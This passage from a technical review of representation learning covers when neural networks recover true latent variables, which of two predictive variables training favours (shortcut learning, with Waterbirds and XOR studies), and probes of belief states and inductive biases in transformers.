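The energy condition excludes that neuron too. Suppose both latents have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class. A neuron equal to z₁ has variance 1 and energy 1 + 1² = 2. The mixed neuron also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 1 + 2 = 3. In the general proof, every pair of latents that shares a neuron adds a positive term to the energy, so at the minimum each neuron responds to one latent.

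Training did not always reach this minimum. With five latents, Zhou and Klindt matched each latent to a neuron and averaged the correlations. Within a million updates, this average reached 0.90 in 3 of 10 runs without weight decay, which penalises large weights, and in all 10 runs with a weight decay of 0.03. Flipping the sign of each latent with probability 0.1 lowered the average from 0.994 to 0.770, and a probability of 0.5 lowered it to 0.049, while allowing negative activations left it at 0.968. The result thus depended much more on non-negative latents than on non-negative neurons, and quantities such as position have no natural minimum of zero.

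The other set of assumptions is that each input's latent vector is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k non-zero entries, and that the label depends on the latents only through n′ weighted sums A\*z, which can be fewer than the latents. In compressed sensing, such sums are known to determine every k-sparse vector if A\* sends no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. If two different k-sparse vectors had the same sums, their difference would be such a vector. Zhou and Klindt prove that, with m ≥ n′, the A of an optimal network sends the same vectors to zero as A\*, so the sparse latents remain recoverable from the activations.

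For example, suppose two neurons represent three latents along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Activations of (0.71, 0.71) could mean that the third latent is 1, or that the first two are both 0.71. The first reading is correct if only one latent is active at a time, but it may be wrong if two can be active together.

The proof gives a unique answer once A is known, but a researcher examining a trained network must also estimate A from the activations. Sparse autoencoders face this harder problem. In tests with 16 latents and 8 activations, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the latents almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time, while an ordinary linear decoder explained about half their variance. Dictionary learning, which estimates the directions without access to the latents, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one active latent and did notably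 worse with more.

### When the assumptions hold only roughly

The theorems require every photograph to contain all the information about its latents. If the lamp hides the cup, no encoder can recover the cup's position. Wu's theorem can determine the generator and the latents' distribution even if the generator isn't invertible, but it needs an invertible generator to determine the latents' values for a particular input. For example, if x = |z| and x = 2, then z could be 2 or −2, however much we know about how the data were generated.

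Other assumptions can hold and still not secure recovery in practice. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, point out that some families of generators can approximate any continuous, one-to-one function arbitrarily closely. So even if a theorem guarantees recovery within such a family, some members will be nearly indistinguishable from a generator for which recovery fails. In their example, two Gaussian latents pass through a piecewise-linear generator that approximates a twist, rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. In theory, the latents are identifiable up to a linear map, but a VAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it during training and learned a simple rotation of the data instead. The same concern seems to apply to Wu's piecewise generators.

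Buchholz and Schölkopf prove a more robust result for generators that nearly preserve small distances. Data from such a generator determine the latents up to a linear map and a small error, and ICA can approximately separate the latents if they are independent and not Gaussian. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a white square moving across a black picture. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances in position match distances between pictures. If the square also changes size, the match is no longer exact, but the distortion stays bounded if position and size do. It is less clear how far photographs or text behave this way.

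Noise can also depend on the latents. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses chest X-rays, where a patient's illness may affect how deeply they breathe in, and both affect many parts of the image. If the resulting violation of the standard assumptions is small enough, the latents are still recoverable up to a smooth invertible transformation. Otherwise, under additional conditions, the error has an upper bound that grows with the violation. A smooth transformation can be nonlinear, so a linear probe could fail even when the latents are recoverable in this sense.

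Researchers can't check recovery directly in most real networks because nobody knows the true latents, but they can check whether separately trained networks agree. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement statistical identifiability, and a match with the generating variables structural identifiability. They compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best one-to-one matching of neurons, the runs' representations differed on average by 21.9% of the representations' diameter. The best linear map reduced the difference to 13.1%. For two runs of the image network ResNet-18, the corresponding figures were 38.2% and 17.5%.

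The runs therefore had more in common than their individual neurons suggested, as we would expect if each run contained a different mixture of similar variables. But this is no evidence that the variables are the true ones, because two networks that both tracked the background in the disc pictures would also agree with each other.

The proof of linear recovery assumes a global optimum, and a low loss is weak evidence that the representation is close to linear in the latents. Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Nielsen and others that two language models can have nearly the same output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still have different representations. The proof uses the log-ratio of every pair of classes, but the loss gives rare classes little weight. If a word has a true probability of one in a million and the network gives it one in a hundred million, its log-probability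 is off by 4.6, yet this adds less than 0.000005 to the divergence.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a true generative process is controversial, and compare it to positing a Platonic reality. They suggest that latents could instead be features extracted from the data, and argue that their mathematics still applies if an invertible function connects those features to the network's activations. Recovering the latents would then show that the activations correspond to a chosen description of the data, though another description might work equally well.

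Finally, the latents must vary in enough directions. If colour and background always agree, the theorem doesn't distinguish between the disc networks A, B and C. If they sometimes disagree and the labels depend only on colour, then at the optimum the part of h that affects the output can't depend on the background. The network's answers then stay correct when the correlation between colour and background changes, as long as the latents stay within the range covered in training. A network that still learns to answer by background doesn't contradict the theorem, because it was trained on finite data and may not have reached the global optimum.

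## Which of two predictive variables training favours

Researchers test which of two variables a network will rely on by building data in which both predict the label, and controlling how reliably and how simply each one predicts it. They call the variable that should determine the answer the core variable, and a proxy for it a shortcut or a spurious feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that rely on simpler predictive variables, sometimes even when a more complex one predicts the label better.

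### An easy variable against a reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave a small network two ways to predict a binary label. Each input had 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy variable, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 carried a hard variable, which required computing an XOR. They kept the hard variable matching the label in 90% of examples and varied the easy variable's match rate from 50% (chance) to 100%. To measure how much a trained network relied on one variable, they tested it on inputs where the other no longer predicted the label.

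When the easy variable was a poor predictor, the networks relied on the hard one. But when the easy variable matched the label in 80% of examples, they relied mainly on it, even though it was wrong twice as often as the hard one. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may explain part of the hard variable's disadvantage.

Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, textures and colours, and trained two standard image networks on labels that two of these properties each predicted perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Probes on untrained networks with random weights gave the same ranking. Probing an untrained network may therefore predict, with little computation, which variable training will favour. However, the ranking depends on the pictures, and classifiers trained on photographs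 often favour texture over shape.

### Predictivity and availability

Factors other than a simple formula can also make a variable easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a variable's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which covers whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify.

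In their synthetic data, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of two latents has a bell-shaped distribution around yμ with variance 1. A larger μ separates the classes more, so the latent's sign matches the label more often. The input is

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where z_s is the shortcut, z_c is the core variable, and w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

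Some reliance on the shortcut is correct here, because the best classifier would use both variables. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core variable, and subtracted the same quantity for the best classifier. When both variables were 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the one with the larger amplification (α). With a large enough difference in α, they relied too much on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut that was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core variable's α produced a clear bias, which was larger in deeper networks. Networks with ReLU or other nonlinear units showed a larger bias than linear ones.

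They explain this difference with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that approximates how a very wide network learns. For a linear network, the learned function is equally sensitive to the amplification of either variable. For a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is thus more sensitive to the variable with the larger product of amplification and class separation. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to class separations of μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive variable when that variable's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's.

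The formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. The proof assumes latents with little variance and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even with these simplifications, the two sensitivities do not differ until the ninth derivative. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that the effect is large enough to matter.

In images, a latent can be more available simply because the object that carries it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two latents, and a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on whichever shape was larger. They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a data set of birds cut from photographs and pasted on to backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training the background usually matches the bird. As they made the background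 more predictive, accuracy on conflict inputs, such as a waterbird on land, fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label are harder to separate outside synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability and found that it rose with this correlation. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds outnumber waterbirds so heavily that answering "landbird" became another shortcut. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

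### A proof that the shortcut can suppress XOR

The kernel account describes a network whose features barely change during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a network that learns its features.

Each input is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. The shortcut is x₃, which equals the label in most examples. In the remaining fraction λ, called the conflict inputs, x₃ is the opposite of the label. The other values are noise.

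The network has one hidden layer of p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x).

The network's answer is the sign of f(x). Four neurons are enough to solve the task without the shortcut, because y = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a new batch of examples at each step, trains both layers.

The shortcut has an advantage from the first training step. While the network's output f is still close to zero, every example has about the same influence on the weights.

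- The average push on its weight for x₃ is a times the average of y·x₃ over the inputs that activate the neuron, counting the others as zero. Since y·x₃ averages 1 − 2λ and about half the inputs activate the neuron, the push is about a(½ − λ).
- The average push on its weight for x₁ is a times the corresponding average of y·x₁, which equals −x₂. But x₂ is positive as often as negative, so this average is close to zero unless the neuron already has a sizeable weight on x₂.

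The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, whereas x₁ and x₂ predict the label only together. The proof derives the consequences of this difference in three stages.

1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight a. From then on, the neuron pushes the answer towards x₃.
2. The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor, but the extra push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage, the network's answer equals x₃ on almost every input.
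3. The third stage takes up most of the training. The network now classifies the majority of examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further learning. If γ is the average margin, the growth of the XOR weights shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ). The network gets the conflict inputs wrong, and these still exert a strong push, but there are too few of them to compensate.

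As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on inputs where they conflict. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for about as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. So besides being learned first, the shortcut prevents the network from learning XOR from this much data.

The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, many neurons and large batches. Its most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the proportion of conflict inputs has to approach zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't show that XOR would remain suppressed forever.

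If λ stays constant, training can eventually favour the core variable. The weight on x₃ stops growing when the margin reaches γ\* = log((1 − λ)/λ), because the conflict inputs then push it down as strongly as the other inputs push it up. Both groups still push the XOR weights up. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, in a simplified model with one neuron, the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ\* and eventually overtakes the shortcut. From a starting weight of 0.001, this takes about 18 units of time when 10% of examples are conflict inputs, and about 84 when 1% are. Conflict inputs therefore affect both how soon the network learns the core variable and whether an observer can tell which variable it follows.

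The paper does not fully prove this for constant λ, but simulations with 100-value inputs and ten neurons are consistent with it. When λ was large enough, the network split into separate groups of neurons for the two variables. After about 500 steps, several neurons had acquired large XOR weights, while others continued to follow the shortcut.

These simulations used new examples at every step. A network trained on a finite data set can memorise the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so learning the core variable does less to reduce its training error. This may be part of why the network in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment favoured the easy variable, even though that variable failed on 20% of the examples.

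### Pretraining, random seeds and learning rates

The amount of pretraining can change which of two predictive variables a model uses. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on different amounts of text. They then fine-tuned them on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical property, such as the form of the main verb, and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contained "the". To see which property each model had followed, they tested it on sentences where the two predicted different labels. Models with little pretraining usually followed the superficial properties, even though they could already represent the grammatical ones. Only the version with by far the most pretraining, about 30 billion words, showed a consistent tendency to use grammar.

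The same data and training method can also produce networks that follow different variables. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The disc networks A, B and C are a simple case. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on the usual test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted pictures.

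The learning rate, the size of each step in gradient descent, also affects which variable training favours. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts across several data sets, including some in which only 2.5% of training examples were conflict inputs. They attribute much of the benefit to the confident mistakes these networks make on conflict inputs during training. The finding is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which assumes a learning rate that shrinks as the inputs get longer. But it means that one can't predict from the data alone which variable training will favour.

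### What happens to the variable that loses

A network that answers by the shortcut may still represent the core variable in its activations. Using probes, Hermann and Lampinen found that they could decode their easy variable from the last hidden layer even when it didn't predict the label. They could reliably decode the hard variable, an XOR of input digits, only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. A probe could recover individual input digits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the XOR but not the result in a usable form.

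In their pictures, the property that training did not favour usually remained decodable above chance. Sometimes, though, it was less decodable than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

Comparing whole sets of activations can hide the variable that training favours less. Hermann and Lampinen trained one network to output both the easy and the hard variable, and its activations closely resembled those of a network that had learned only the easy one. The later paper *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) covers other properties that can bias such representations.

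Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether the core variable was still usable in larger image networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took networks trained on data such as Waterbirds, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on a balanced set in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This recovered much of the accuracy the networks had lost on conflict inputs. The last layer computes only weighted sums, so the frozen layers must already have represented the bird in a form that a linear probe could largely decode.

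Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) conclude in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut, while deep layers mostly "forget" the core variable. This seems at first to conflict with recovering the bird by retraining the last layer, which would be impossible if the deep layers had erased it.

Their definition of forgetting resolves most of the apparent conflict. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the background didn't predict the bird, and the others on skewed data, in which it almost always did. They ran both kinds of training in parallel so that each block could adapt to the others. A set of blocks counts as forgetting the core variable if the error remains high when those blocks are trained on skewed data and all later blocks are trained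 on clean data.

By this definition, the last layer's share of the forgetting is the error that disappears when only that layer has clean training. In Waterbirds, this was 67% to 80% of the extra error, depending on the type of network. The table shows what the reported averages imply for ResNet-18. Its middle two rows are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training of the first five blocks | Training of the last layer | Error on clean test data |
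|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 2.1% |
| clean | skewed | about 2.2% |
| skewed | clean | about 7.4% |
| skewed | skewed | 18.2% |

The third row resembles last-layer retraining. A clean last layer removes about two thirds of the extra error, so the earlier layers must still carry much of the information about the bird. Most of the extra error comes from the last layer failing to use this information rather than from the network forgetting it. The remaining third comes from the earlier blocks, and no new last layer of this kind removed it.

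The two results therefore agree on Waterbirds, and Tsoy and Konstantinov also estimate how much error may remain after last-layer retraining. The estimate is rough because they trained the last layer together with the others, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it afterwards. It also measures average error on clean data, while research on Waterbirds usually reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

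The second row shows that the earlier layers also matter. When they were trained on clean data, training the last layer on skewed data added almost no error. The backgrounds were just as predictive for that layer, but the features it received evidently made the bird easier to use.

Networks do not always encode shortcuts in shallow layers, and the depth seems to depend on what the shortcut is. In a version of the CIFAR-10 image data with a small digit stamped in one corner as the shortcut, DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer, acquired most of its reliance on the digit in the second and third blocks. In CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces where the person's gender was a shortcut for hair colour, about 60% of the encoding took place in the fifth block for all four types of network. A corner digit is simpler than a person's apparent gender. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing the layers to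 retrain for each data set and network separately.

All of these figures come from networks that were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such networks probably had features for birds before they saw Waterbirds. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR network started from random weights, and the variable that training did not favour was much harder to recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory also suggests that starting from random weights can leave too little for a new last layer to recover, because the XOR weights stay small in the regime their theorem covers. When conflict inputs are common enough for some neurons to learn XOR, a new last layer could give those neurons more weight, which LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest is why last-layer retraining works.

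### Classifiers that model the whole input

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x). A generative classifier learns the probability of an input given a label, p(x|y), and chooses the label that maximises p(x|y)p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts. A discriminative network can reach a low loss on most Waterbirds pictures by using the background, after which those pictures contribute little to further training. A generative classifier must still model the bird, because it learns the probability of the whole picture.

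For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a test picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise given each possible label, and chose the label that produced the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for the label. To classify a new comment, they chose the marker that made its text most probable.

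The table compares accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy after a shift. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity), the shifted figure is worst-group accuracy. For Camelyon17, it is accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital, and for FMoW (satellite images), it is accuracy in the worst region in later years. The middle column gives the best result among the standard method and three other discriminative methods.

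| Data set | Ordinary data: standard, generative | Shifted data: best discriminative | Shifted data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8%, 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4%, 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2%, 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1%, 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6%, 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best after every shift, but its gain was large only on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. On CelebA, it beat the best discriminative method by half a percentage point. On CivilComments, it gained 3.3 points on the worst group but lost 10.8 points on ordinary data compared with the standard method.

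These results don't show that generative classifiers outperform last-layer retraining as Kirichenko and colleagues used it. Li and colleagues assumed the backgrounds were unlabelled, so their version of the method could balance the labels but not the combinations of label and background. This version's accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 31.6%. Li and colleagues also trained every model from random weights, which made the comparison fair but left the discriminative networks without the pretrained features that last-layer retraining can use.

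Li and colleagues tested other explanations for the advantage. The generative image classifier had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative one had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, they compared training objectives in networks of the same design and size. Learning p(y|x) gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Learning to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, gave 35.4%. Learning p(x|y) gave 61.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from modelling the text separately for each label, not merely from learning more about text.

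Using the method takes a lot of computation, because the model must evaluate every input once for each possible label, and a diffusion model needs several noisy copies of the input for each label. Li and colleagues describe the computation their diffusion classifiers currently require as "impractically high".

A generative classifier doesn't always rely on the core variable either. Li and colleagues also studied a simple case in which the core variable equals y plus noise and a shortcut matches y in 90% of examples. They used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a normal distribution. With unlimited data, it weights each of these variables by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. If the shortcut is always +1 or −1, its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The core variable's weight depends on its noise. If the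 noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the weight is 2/0.15², or about 89, so the core variable dominates the answer.

If the standard deviation rises to 0.6, the core variable's weight falls to about 5.6, not much more than the shortcut's. In simulations with that much noise, the generative method did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and conflict inputs. When the noise was lower, the generative method had an advantage because the core variable matched the label so consistently. But a real core variable may be noisier than its proxy.

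## Models trained on synthetic data whose latents are known

In the experiments on shortcuts, researchers planted two predictive variables in the data and tested which one a network's answers followed. Researchers who design the whole process that generates the data can also calculate what an ideal predictor would infer from each input. They can then check whether a network's activations match that inference, the true latents or something else.

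### Beliefs about a hidden state

Most of the theorems on recovering latents assume that each input determines its latents, but the first few tokens of a sequence often don't. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this case by training transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a token and moves to its next hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The transformer sees the tokens and learns to predict the next one.

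One small process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random". State S₀ emits 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ emits 1 and moves to S_R, and S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can't always tell which state the process is in. Their best estimate is a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

Let η be the row of these probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

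η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. For example, suppose all three states are equally likely and the first token is 1. S₁ always emits 1, which contributes 1/3. S_R emits it half the time, which contributes 1/6, and S₀ never does. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the process has moved from S₁ to S_R, and 1/3 that it has moved from S_R to S₀.

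| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and the centre is the starting point.

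A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. For example, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "1, 0" and after "0, 1". But the token after that is always 0 if the sequence was "0, 1", and is 1 three quarters of the time if it was "1, 0". A network that treated the two sequences alike would make worse predictions one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states by fitting a linear map from the activations to the correct probabilities. They first used a process with three states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional slice of the last layer's 64 dimensions showed nearly the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state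 belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the triangle's centre.

Another process emitted two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of variance explained) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole arrangement, so the researchers had to join the activations of all layers to find it. This fits the theory, because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

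These transformers therefore represented the best available estimate of the hidden state, which equals the state itself only when the tokens determine it. By the definition used here, a belief state is a proxy for the hidden state, and its accuracy depends on the process staying the same. Suppose the process in the small example changed so that the random token was 1 in 90% of cases. After a single 1, the correct probability of S_R would be 0.53, but a network that kept the old update rule would still represent 0.67, and a probe for the old belief state would continue to score perfectly.

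The linear maps show that one can decode the belief states, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them to update its predictions. A network doesn't need to represent belief states linearly to predict well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves the XOR process without doing so. They also cite a follow-up in which Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time.

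All the tested processes had three to five hidden states. For a board game or natural language, the belief state would have more dimensions than the activations, so a network could store only a compressed version, and we don't know what that version would leave out. The hidden states are also not unique, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect the geometry to reflect the smallest of these models.

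### How much a probe could have found

After "1, 0" in the small process, no probe can identify the hidden state more than half the time, however good the network is. A low probe score may therefore reflect the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against two reference points. Let T be the variable that the probe predicts, I the full input and O a simpler part of it. Then

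floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, so the floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O alone. The ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the full input. Their difference is the headroom, and the normalized score is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and 1 when it recovers all the information about T in the full input.

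Garg tested this on transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect μ. Each study reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ² due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that is never given to the network. An estimate's total variance around μ is therefore σᵢ² + τ², and the study should receive the weight wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

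Two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.9 should have weights of 10 and 1.1 if τ² is 0, but 1.7 and 0.7 if τ² is 0.5. To weight studies well, a network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The main probe target was log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of the weights. O contained only the sampling variances, and I contained both the sampling variances and the estimates.

τ² usually accounted for most of the total variance in the training data, but sampling variance did in the shifted data. Garg knew the generating process, so the exact floors and ceilings could be computed by numerical integration. The table shows results for the largest network, which had 794,000 parameters.

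| Target | Data | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log S₁ | as in training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| log S₁ | shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| τ² | as in training | 0.64 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| τ² | shifted | 0.34 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The probe scores fell under the shift, but the ceilings fell even further, because the scatter of the estimates is less informative about τ² in noisier studies. The probe still recovered about the same share of the available information, so the lower scores need not mean that the shift damaged the representation.

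Headroom can shrink in two ways, and Garg proves a bound for each. Let Z be the hidden variable, here τ².

- The target may barely depend on Z. If T changes at a rate of at most L(O) as Z changes, the headroom is at most E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T). In the meta-analysis, very large sampling variances would make wᵢ almost equal to 1/σᵢ², so one could calculate log S₁ without knowing τ². The floor would rise towards the ceiling, and a high probe score would be no evidence that the network had inferred τ².
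- The input may reveal little about Z. If T varies by at most M as Z varies, the headroom is at most M²/(2 Var(T)) times the mutual information between Z and the additional inputs, given O. In this case, the ceiling falls towards the floor.

For log S₁, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the loss came from the input containing less information about this variable.

Comparing the probe with a baseline would not have been enough to reveal this. Adding the activations to a linear probe on the sampling variances achieved about 95% of the R² gain available to a linear probe, both before and after the shift. The gain itself fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which alone would again have suggested damage.

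Although U stayed stable under the shift, prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest of the networks. Before the shift, the error was within 3% of that of an oracle, an ideal estimator that knows τ², but afterwards it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the oracle's. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ², but Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ². The network may therefore have represented log S₁ about as well as the data allowed and still used it badly.

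### Which variables carry over to new tasks

Another way to study a network's variables is to teach it something new and see how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method it calls an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a trained network on many small data sets whose labels depend only on the true state, such as the position on a board. A network that generalises by this state should give the same answer to inputs that share a state, and often different answers to inputs that don't.

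Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Under Newtonian mechanics, the future of each orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But when the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

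They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the predictions. For each of five samples of solar systems, the search returned a different formula, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and never Newton's law. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a nearest-neighbour model that received the true state.

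The data could partly explain this failure. In the simulation, the sun hardly moves and the planets don't affect one another, so an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. In Garg's terms, the ceiling for the size of the force could be low, whereas the nearest-neighbour model received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues partly guarded against this problem. When predicting both the direction and size of forces in our solar system, they rescaled the forces in each orbit to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. When predicting only the size, they included two labelled moments from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their masses, and the search returned m₁/eʳ.

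The experiments are good evidence that the network did not extend Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence that it learned five other laws, because a formula search can return almost any formula when the predictions are inaccurate.

Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples at a time. One score measured how consistently the network answered when different move sequences led to the same board. Another measured how well it distinguished different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. These scores depend only on whether two boards are the same, so they don't penalise a network for coding discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

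| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards distinguished | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Training on Othello did not improve either score, even though the trained network's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. It is still hard to conclude that the network had learned nothing useful about the board. In a separate test (last column), the researchers fine-tuned both networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, and earlier training helped a great deal. The test with random labels was also narrow, because its 210 ten-move openings were reorderings of the same moves. A network that represents both the board and the order of the moves could use either to generalise from 100 random labels.

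Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.458 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.625 when they didn't. The other four types of network they tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

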